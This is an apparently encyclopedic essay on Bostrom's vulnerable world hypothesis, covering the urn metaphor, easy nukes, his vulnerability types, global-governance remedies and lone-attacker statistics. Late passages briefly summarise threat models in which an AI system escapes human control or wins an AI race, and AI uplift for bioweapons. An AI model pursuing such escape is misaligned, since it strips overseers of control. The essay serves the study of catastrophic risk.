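# Cheap weapons of mass harm and the case for global policing: the vulnerable world argument against many independent states

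## The argument and where it comes from

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and stated it most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). At present only a few governments can kill hundreds of millions of people. If a future invention gave ordinary people that power, a few of them would probably use it, and no existing government could reliably stop them. The hypothesis can be used to argue against a world of many independent states, because each state decides for itself how closely to police its people, and a killer who finds one lax country may threaten all the others.

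### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white. None has been black so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

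He adds three details to this crude picture. The balls have textures that hint at their colour, so people have some choice over what they draw. Strings tie some balls together, so that drawing one drags out others. And many people reach into the urn, each hoping for money or reputation. This last detail matters for politics, because a government that recognizes a dark ball can hold back its own scientists but not everyone else's.

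To show what a black ball might look like, he turns to nuclear history. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. The "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that physics had turned out otherwise, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

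In the imagined history, Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein nevertheless convince President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The many physicists who lose their jobs now have time to wonder what the government is hiding. Some of them work it out, and not all of them keep it secret. Spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway.

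After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to control the materials. They cannot abolish metal, and although they can ban glass and confiscate batteries, broken panes lie everywhere and people hide what they have. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity. The authorities pay informers, raid private homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse completely, and the danger returns whenever a later society relearns how to make sheet glass and electric current.

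In this scenario, hundreds of people among the world's billions would each destroy one city, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Their combined damage would destroy civilization, and they would not have to coordinate. No one person does this alone, because that would mean building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities without being caught.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, so energy was never the expensive part. Nuclear bombs stay out of private hands largely because no easy way of making the fissile material is known. This is partly luck, because nobody in 1933 could have counted on that difficulty.

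### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world could still save itself, since the prediction of devastation applies only if the political order stays as it is.

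He calls that order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. The first is limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and means of interception to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out a seriously illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that they can only solve together, especially when they see vital security interests at stake. The third is the diversity of human motives. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

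Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's phrase also covers disorder within states. Murder, for example, is illegal everywhere but still happens in the best-governed countries. Societies survive this because one murderer can kill only a limited number of people.

An event counts as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the loss of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With some eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold also far exceeds the Great Depression, which reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, with most of the loss recovered within a few years.

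Bostrom sets the threshold for harm below human extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be great enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government. A person who values living in a sovereign state might well give that up to avoid a nuclear holocaust. The threshold is still very high. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fall short of it by several orders of magnitude, so a record of terrorists killing thousands of people does not by itself support the hypothesis.

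### The case against many independent states

A world could be vulnerable in several ways, including through war between states, through the small harms of very many people and through accident. The case against fragmentation, that is, against dividing the world into many jurisdictions that no higher authority can compel, rests mainly on the danger from individuals and small groups. Bostrom makes it in pieces across his paper. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

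1. The means of mass harm become cheap and easy to use.
2. Some people would use them, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Only near-perfect preventive policing can stop those people.
4. Independent states will not all provide such policing.
5. So a world of independent states cannot make itself safe.

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology, and easy nukes only illustrate it. Bostrom considers biology the most likely real case, since a single release of a sufficiently bad pathogen could do as much harm as hundreds of bombs. The premise would be false if mass killing stayed hard, either because the necessary skill, materials and organization did not become much easier to obtain, or because the easily available methods could only kill on a modest scale.

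He bases premise 2 on the number and variety of people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment can deter, though he does not derive this figure from data. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. Evidence that such people are far rarer, or that those who exist are too disorganized to finish even an easy task, would refute the premise. The evidence would have to be strong, because for the worst technologies a single willing person is enough.

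Bostrom reaches premise 3 by elimination. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret. Control of materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, and threats of punishment fail against people who accept their own ruin. The remaining option is to catch attackers beforehand, and the police would have to stop almost all of them. If 8,000 people each attempt an attack and the police stop 99 per cent of them, 80 succeed. If one success is enough to devastate civilization, even stopping 9,999 in every 10,000 attempts would leave a better than even chance of devastation. The premise would fail if a less intrusive measure worked, for example if attackers needed a machine that few firms sell, or if defences made the attacks survivable. The outlook would be worse for everybody if no police force, national or global, could reach the required reliability.

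Premise 4 concerns governments. A state might decline to watch its citizens continuously because its constitution protects privacy or because its people value their freedom. Bostrom compares such a state, even if otherwise well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He holds that if a pathogen were deadly enough, even one such state would be unacceptable. He doubts that fear would bring every government into line in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, under which states successfully dealt with ozone depletion. If states facing a plain common danger usually behaved as they did over ozone, the premise would be doubtful. The premise would also matter much less if a lax jurisdiction gave attackers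 little practical help.

The argument also assumes that the harm crosses borders, a premise missing from the list. The argument is therefore stronger for germs than for explosives, because a pandemic spreads across borders unaided, while a bomb has to be carried and a well-policed country could hope to stop it at the frontier. The conclusion is only that many independent states fail to prevent the harm, and it does not follow that a single world government would succeed. If lone attackers would escape a global police force about as often as they escape national ones, there would be little case for centralization.

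Bostrom thinks it is unsafe for governments to wait until a black ball appears before acting. Treaties can take decades to negotiate and a full surveillance system would take years to build, but in a bad case governments might have only days or hours of warning.

### What Bostrom does not claim

He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false on present evidence. He lists serious dangers in both universal surveillance and global government, and states that he offers no judgement on whether the world should adopt them on balance.

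He claims that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen policing and global governance, meaning a reason that has some weight but that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who puts that probability at 1 per cent should give the reason about a tenth of the weight that someone who puts it at 10 per cent should.

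The argument calls for narrower powers than the phrase "world government" suggests. Policing would have to suppress only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and global governance would have to settle only disputes that could devastate civilization if left unresolved. But the global authority need not be democratic, or even legitimate. In theory, one superpower could fill the role if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

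### Forerunners and the opposite view

Much of this argument was in circulation before 2019. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put great destructive power within reach of individuals who had only the knowledge. Because the products of these technologies could copy themselves, a small release might grow without limit. Joy therefore held the first two premises, but his remedy was relinquishment, by which he meant that humanity should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and extremely damaging, though he favours avoiding particular lines of research. Their positions are closer than this contrast suggests,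 because Joy conceded that relinquishment would have to be verified on an unprecedented scale, with a loss of privacy that people would resist.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's essay in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and applies its reasoning to artificial intelligence. He fears that AI will give an expert's skill to people who want to kill but have so far lacked that skill.

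The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality could kill everyone. One person's mistake could do the same, which is easy to overlook when the argument is about malicious people. Rees also suspected that the world might never reach that point, because millions of people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks well before anyone could build a doomsday device. Repeated disasters of this kind might wear society down until technology went backwards. On this view the danger is a long decline rather than a single black ball. In the New Statesman (2014), he explained that he had never expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

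Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with what he calls the friendly world hypothesis. He formulates it roughly as the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He believes that most people who work in science and technology assume this without having argued for it, as he did for most of his life. He means the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, but both would be true in a world where technology was very likely to kill a fifth of humanity and very unlikely to kill the rest.

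Nielsen asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. He imagines a planet where they do. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium thinly coated with oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to expect one. But magnesium, once lit, burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned the chemistry could set the sands on fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a civilization could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

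He also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology people might ever invent, far more than anyone could examine. A catastrophic invention would refute the friendly view, but it wouldn't show that the catastrophe had been close to inevitable. An invention's destructiveness also depends on its surroundings. Fire does much less damage in a city with fire engines, building codes and flame-resistant materials, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

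## Which vulnerabilities need policing and which need global governance

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who causes the devastation and why. Some need close surveillance of individuals, and others need an authority that can overrule governments. Few need both, so the response required depends on which type the world is likely to face.

### Individuals: easy nukes and bio-doom

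A Type-1, or individual-level, vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would make devastation extremely likely under the present order. The standard example is "easy nukes".

The more destruction each use of a weapon causes, the harder the weapon can be to make and still threaten civilization. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotonnes. Well-resourced terrorists would be much more dangerous in that world than in ours, but most cities would probably survive, so the scenario might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team needs a year to produce a germ that kills billions after a single release. Only one team anywhere would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably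 fall within a few years. He points out that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

A Type-1 vulnerability can involve either moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause or extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause. If each attack kills 100,000 people, attackers must succeed 12,000 times to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, but a germ that kills that many has to be released only once. Police who stopped nine in ten bombers might therefore save civilization, though the loss of cities would be appalling, while the same success rate against germ-makers would not be enough.

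### Governments: the safe first strike

In a state-level vulnerability, or Type-2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. This vulnerability comes from a change in the reward for using the weapons, which need not become any easier to make.

Bostrom's example starts from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Missile submarines did much to make this possible, because an attacker was unlikely to find them all at once. Among the alternatives, keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely, while a country with enough hardened missile silos to guarantee retaliation would also have had enough missiles to threaten a first strike.

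The "safe first strike" scenario removes the protections against a nuclear first strike. Submarines are easy to track, each nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches are so hard to detect that nobody can fire back on warning. Whoever attacks first destroys the other side and survives relatively unscathed. Even if neither government wants a war, each has reason to strike because the other does. Reality may have come closer to this than people believed at the time. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

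The two types of vulnerability differ in how unusual the motive for causing harm must be. The danger from a doomsday germ arises when so many people could release it that they probably include one of the very unusual people who would. Very few governments could launch a nuclear first strike, so the danger there arises when an ordinary government would have good reason to launch one.

### Everyone: worse global warming

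In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and clean energy harder to develop. No driver or factory owner could destroy civilization alone, and none of them wants to. Bostrom admits that complex life might never have evolved on a planet with such a sensitive climate. He suggests a less remote case, in which an industrial chemical that doesn't occur in nature affects the climate only after a long delay.

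MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what might follow if AI greatly accelerated research, describe a future form of global warming caused by waste heat instead of greenhouse gases. If fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, their heat would warm the planet by about 25 degrees. The danger is remote, because that is about 5,000 times as much power as humanity produces now, but every plant owner would profit from adding to it.

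### Accident: surprising strangelets

Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk, where the default outcome is that people accidentally devastate civilization. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who analysed this possibility found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake.

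The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 is a precedent for this kind of miscalculation. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatonnes, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatonnes. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they happened to be correct.

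Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have acted the same way without a rival. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had known of a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway because they feared that Hitler would get one first. If the atmosphere had ignited, Bostrom would class the disaster as Type-2a, even though nobody intended it, because rivalry pushed them into taking the risk.

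### What each remedy can do

Bostrom doesn't provide a table of remedies, but his separate remarks on them can be arranged in one. He says little about remedies for Type-0 vulnerabilities, and several entries for that type follow from its definition.

| Type | Preventive policing | Global governance | Changed motives | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Often enough, if every state does it | Necessary where a state refuses to police | Little help, except while few people can use the technology | Almost no help |
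| Type-2a (safe first strike) | No direct help; may make matters worse | Can be enough | Considerable help, because few governments matter | Little help if only one side is careful |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Seldom necessary | Necessary against states that leave the cost to others | Little help | Almost no help |
| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | No help, since nobody is breaking a law | Can make others wait once somebody suspects the danger | No help, since nobody wants the harm | The main remedy, if everyone is careful |

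Preventive policing is the natural remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because the harm comes from people whom a state can watch and arrest. If every state did this well enough, no authority above them would be necessary. With Type-2b vulnerabilities, a state can usually act later. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom's exception is a "runaway mob", which police would have to stop early because it kills everyone who refuses to join and so keeps growing.

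Global governance is the natural remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities. A world authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. Bostrom calls the solution trivial once such an authority exists. Creating the authority is harder, because a government that fears a first strike will also fear giving up its weapons. Still, inspectors would need to watch only arms factories and missile bases, not every citizen. For Type-2b, the authority would make each state bear its share of the cost. For Type-1, global governance becomes necessary only if some states will not police their own people.

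Both remedies are therefore needed mainly for Type-1 dangers where states are reluctant to act, and for a few Type-2b dangers such as the mob. Bostrom still thinks the hypothesis gives some reason to develop both capacities, because only the two together would protect against most kinds of black ball. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason. On his account, someone who expected only first-strike dangers would have no reason to accept pervasive surveillance.

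Changing people's motives works best when the danger depends on only a few people. Bostrom writes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. With a Type-1 vulnerability, the worst technologies need only one willing user, so reducing the number of such people achieves little until it reaches zero. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 such people exist and that devastation might take anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group helps only if devastation takes more than 5,000 attackers, which is true in about 7.5 per cent of cases. Screening is more useful early on, when only the staff of certain laboratories could use a new technology. But screening rules differ between countries, so a dangerous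 applicant can look for a country with lax rules.

For Type-2b vulnerabilities, Bostrom asks how much money it would take to tempt half of humanity into a harmful act. He guesses that saving less than 1 per cent of their yearly income might be enough. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1 to tempt them, they would avoid disaster only in cases where the act saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

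Caution helps mainly with Type-0 vulnerabilities, and even there one laboratory's caution achieves nothing if careless laboratories soon do the same work. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in a "tech tree" to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Cautious people could use the map to see where to slow down, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon. Bostrom warns that research into risks can itself spread dangerous information.

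### How a remedy for one danger can worsen another

Strong control at home may increase the danger of conflict between states. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He allows that better surveillance might help, for example by making it easier to verify compliance with arms treaties. But if states have no reliable way to settle their disputes, he finds a harmful overall effect just as plausible.

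The history gives this claim only modest support. Taxes and conscription supply a war directly, but a system for finding people who grow pathogens helps a war effort only if the government also uses it for other purposes. Governments might well do that. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI surveillance to help authoritarian governments find dissenters, as well as bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. A government that has silenced its critics can go to war with less resistance at home.

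*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a related trade-off when it rates the dangers of four ways the world might handle advanced AI. If companies carry on much as they do now, it rates the danger from malicious or careless users as high and the danger of war as medium. If the United States instead runs a national project to build advanced AI first and control its development everywhere, the danger of misuse falls to low but the danger of war rises to high, because the project would keep the technology from terrorists while provoking an arms race with other states. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI work, the option they rate safest. The trade-off is still plausible, and it counts against Bostrom's suggestion that one dominant superpower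 could serve as the global authority, since trying to become that superpower might start the war the authority is meant to prevent.

### Cases that straddle the types

Suppose a government makes a pathogen that no private group could make, and gives it to a group that wants to release it. The group belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but the weapon is hard to produce, so Type-1 does not fit. The government may be acting from ordinary motives, such as hurting a rival without open war, which makes the case closer to Type-2a. Police might catch the group, but the government could keep supplying others, so a lasting remedy has to restrain the government.

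Individuals within a state can also gain control of its weapons. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but many more people may be physically able to launch one. For a weapon of this kind, the important safeguard is control over officers and officials, rather than general surveillance or world government.

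An accident in a state laboratory could belong to any of three types. If the laboratory works on dangerous germs because its government fears that a rival is doing the same, the accident is Type-2a by Bostrom's test. If scientists everywhere would have judged the work worthwhile but overlooked a danger, the accident is closer to Type-0. Bostrom does not discuss a third possibility, that many laboratories might each accept a small, known chance of a leak, and the chances might add up to near certainty over time. This has the structure of Type-2b, with a small risk in place of a small harm. In all three cases the remedy is to inspect laboratories and enforce safety rules, which does not require watching most citizens.

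An AI system that acts on its own is harder to place in Bostrom's typology, which sorts dangers by the motives of people and states. He classes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as Type-2a. In such a race, a leading developer might have to choose between releasing a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) instead treats loss of control as a separate danger, alongside falling behind a rival and starting a war, because the AI might win the race rather than any state. The two accounts are compatible. Rivalry explains why people would release an unsafe system, but agreement between states would do little good once the system had escaped.

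*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to escape human control as soon as something triggers it. The playbook argues that economic and strategic pressures make it implausible that society will avoid this state, so safeguards would have to hold for as long as the system is in service. A police force that watches people for signs of a plot is poorly suited to restraining an AI system.

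*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another risk that doesn't fit the typology neatly. It contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and other lesser harms weaken institutions over years, until a modest shock causes a collapse. As in Type-2b, no single act is decisive. But global warming, a Type-2b case, has one main cause, which a treaty can limit. The accumulative harms come from different people with different motives and reinforce one another, so neither a police force nor a world authority would have an obvious first thing to forbid.

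### Engineered pathogens and AI

Recent writing on engineered pathogens treats states as a danger, as well as the lone killers and small groups people usually worry about. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a report by RAND, an American research organization, on attacks roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The report sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, though a state is easier to deter. Some groups driven by ideology are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. This agrees with Bostrom's distinction between dangers that call for intercepting attackers and those that call for restraining governments, although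 most of the attacks RAND considered could fall well short of his threshold.

At the state level, the danger from pathogens is an arms race driven by suspicion, rather than a safe first strike. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, points out that biological weapons may be cheap and devastating but are also slow and unpredictable. A government therefore has little to gain from using one first, least of all a contagious one that could spread back to its own people. But the article warns that if the United States pursues superiority in AI, China might conclude that the United States also wants biological weapons, and feel pressed to respond. The resulting arms race would put more dangerous germs in more laboratories, which increases the chance of an accident or a theft even if no government orders an attack.

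AI as a whole also raises both kinds of danger. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND (2025) warned that AI could guide people without expertise through making a weapon, which is a Type-1 concern. He also warned of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind, which is a safe first strike. His other concerns include shifts in the balance of power, AI systems that act independently, and a race so tense that it starts a war.

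Rendall and colleagues develop the first-strike worry. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts this, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They answer that mistaken fears could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. AI capability is also harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. If they are right, a state-level danger could arise before the technology works, as long as governments believe that it soon will, whereas a Type-1 danger requires a weapon that works.

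Official and expert classifications of risk often don't distinguish between individuals and states. The International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers biological and chemical attacks, whoever carries them out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a single category for dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure. Such categories are convenient for listing harms but less useful for choosing a remedy, since a police force that could stop every amateur would not stop a government's own weapons programme.

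A danger can also change type. A weapon that only a few states can make is at most a state-level danger, and treaties between those states may be enough to contain it. If the weapon keeps getting cheaper and easier to make, small groups will eventually be able to make it too, and those treaties will no longer be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to push biological weapons in this direction by making gene synthesis cheaper and reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

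## Whether the means of mass harm have become cheaper

The case against many independent states starts from a forecast that the means of mass harm will become cheap and easy to use. The forecast would be easier to believe if individuals and small groups already did more damage than they used to. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that they did in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper written before that paper was formally published. He noted that many people in the technology industry thought so, but he had yet to see anyone produce a data series with a rising trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes.

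### Kelly, Sandberg and Schneier

Hanson quoted two people who had looked for such a trend. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued in 2012, in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, that a person alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts how many enemies one person could kill with a single weapon, and none gave a number beyond the hundreds. A person could do about as much harm with fire or poison, or by sinking a ship, as with a machine gun. Kelly admitted that he had not searched the news for counterexamples, and asked readers to send him any they knew of.

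Kelly suspected that the same limit applied to teams. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 150 people each, or fewer if their supporters are counted. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or roughly one to three people per worker. He explains that more powerful weapons take more people to build and operate, and each additional person might refuse.

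The Manhattan Project figure is weak support for this, because it divides the deaths by the number of people who built the bombs. Most of those workers did not know what they were making, and an aircraft crew of twelve dropped the first bomb. Bostrom's argument depends on how many people have to agree to an attack, which can be far fewer than the number who made the weapon possible.

Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, compared how lethal weapons are per dollar. He used an index devised by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which estimates how many people a weapon could kill under ideal conditions. Lethality on this index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.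 He gave these results in a short social media post rather than a full study, but they suggest why Kelly might be correct. If lethality per dollar stays the same, attackers need bigger budgets to kill more people, and most lone attackers have small budgets.

In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view. He argued that guns, explosives and malicious software keep getting more powerful, so one attacker can destroy more than ever. Averages are misleading here because the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Like Bostrom, he worried about "the weakest-controlled member of the weakest-controlled country". Schneier thought attackers' power seemed to be growing exponentially, but he gave no figures, so Hanson's complaint applies to him too.

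### What lone attackers have done

The US Department of Justice funded one of the longest data series on lone attackers, *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, in which Hamm and Spaaij (2015) tried to list every American who had committed political violence alone and without taking orders from a group. They found 38 such people from 1940 to 2000, who carried out 171 attacks and killed 98 people, and 45 from 2001 to 2013, who carried out 45 attacks and killed 55.

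Hamm and Spaaij concluded that lone-wolf terrorism was not becoming more lethal, but this depends on the measure used. Between the two periods, deaths per attacker fell from 2.6 to 1.2, while deaths per attack rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and deaths per year from 1.6 to 4.2. The per-attacker and per-attack figures moved in opposite directions because the earlier attackers included serial bombers such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who struck 16 times over 17 years, while the later attackers struck only once each.

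The conclusion was soon out of date anyway. Worth (2016), in *Lone Wolf Attacks Are Becoming More Common — And More Deadly*, reported that the updated database already showed more attacks and more deaths for the 2010s than for any earlier decade, even before the researchers added the 49 people killed by one man at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016. The deadliest lone attacker until then had killed 18 people over four years. Even so, 49 deaths is well within the limit Kelly proposed.

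Figures from other countries are similar. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* describes a dataset of 923 attacks in 64 countries between 2010 and 2024, about half of them in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The average attack killed one person, and nearly three-quarters killed nobody. Attacks became more frequent after 2015, but most were still non-fatal. War on the Rocks summarized earlier international data by Spaaij, in which lone attackers killed 0.62 people per attack, against 1.6 for terrorist attacks in general. This supports Kelly's point that groups kill more people. The data did not include Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and including him would have pushed the trend for lone attackers upward.

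Mass shootings, most of which have no political motive, give an equally mixed picture. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* reports that mass public shootings in the United States have become steadily more frequent since 1966 and have killed an average of 3.4 people each. The yearly numbers are small and erratic. The institute (2025) counted 16 attacks in 2023 and 6 in 2024, and *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counted 20 in 2025, all by men acting alone. Yet 2025 was on course to have the fewest mass killings since 2006, according to Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025), which used a database of incidents in which four or more people die. Most of the 20 shootings fell below that threshold, since they killed 36 people in total.

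A count limited to shootings can also miss a shift to a deadlier method, which is the kind of change that matters most for the vulnerable world hypothesis. The first attack on the 2025 list began when a man drove into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Schildkraut and colleagues leave those deaths out of their total because he did not shoot the victims. Including them would raise the year's toll from 36 to 50.

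### What the record can say about catastrophe

Together, these series show more frequent attacks but no steady growth in how much harm one person can do. That counts against Schneier's suggestion of an exponential trend, at least for attacks people have carried out. It is much weaker evidence about attacks larger than any so far. The threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, is more than 20 million times the toll in Orlando.

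The absence of such an attack proves little. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its probability per trial is below 3/*n*. For 923 attacks without a catastrophe, the limit is about 0.3 per cent per attack. At the dataset's average of roughly 60 attacks a year, that would allow one catastrophe every five years. Nobody believes the true rate is near that high, but this is mostly because of what people know about the weapons attackers can get, not because of the count of past attacks.

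The rule also assumes that future attackers will have the same means as past ones. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a wartime chief of staff who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off, and experience with every earlier bomb supported him. Similarly, in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, a graph of deaths caused by lone attackers would stay flat until somebody discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon. Hanson's challenge is therefore a good answer to people who think the world has visibly been growing more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose claim is about future inventions. To assess that claim, it is more useful to look at what currently stops people from making the worst weapons.

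### Nuclear weapons

Anyone who wants such a weapon needs the materials, the equipment to process them, the knowledge that can be written down, and the practical skill that people learn by doing. Having the necessary skill usually requires a team.

Knowledge was the first requirement for building a nuclear weapon to become easy to obtain. In the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb needed only plutonium oxide, explosives and a few things from a hardware store. According to Nielsen, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out such a design for himself.

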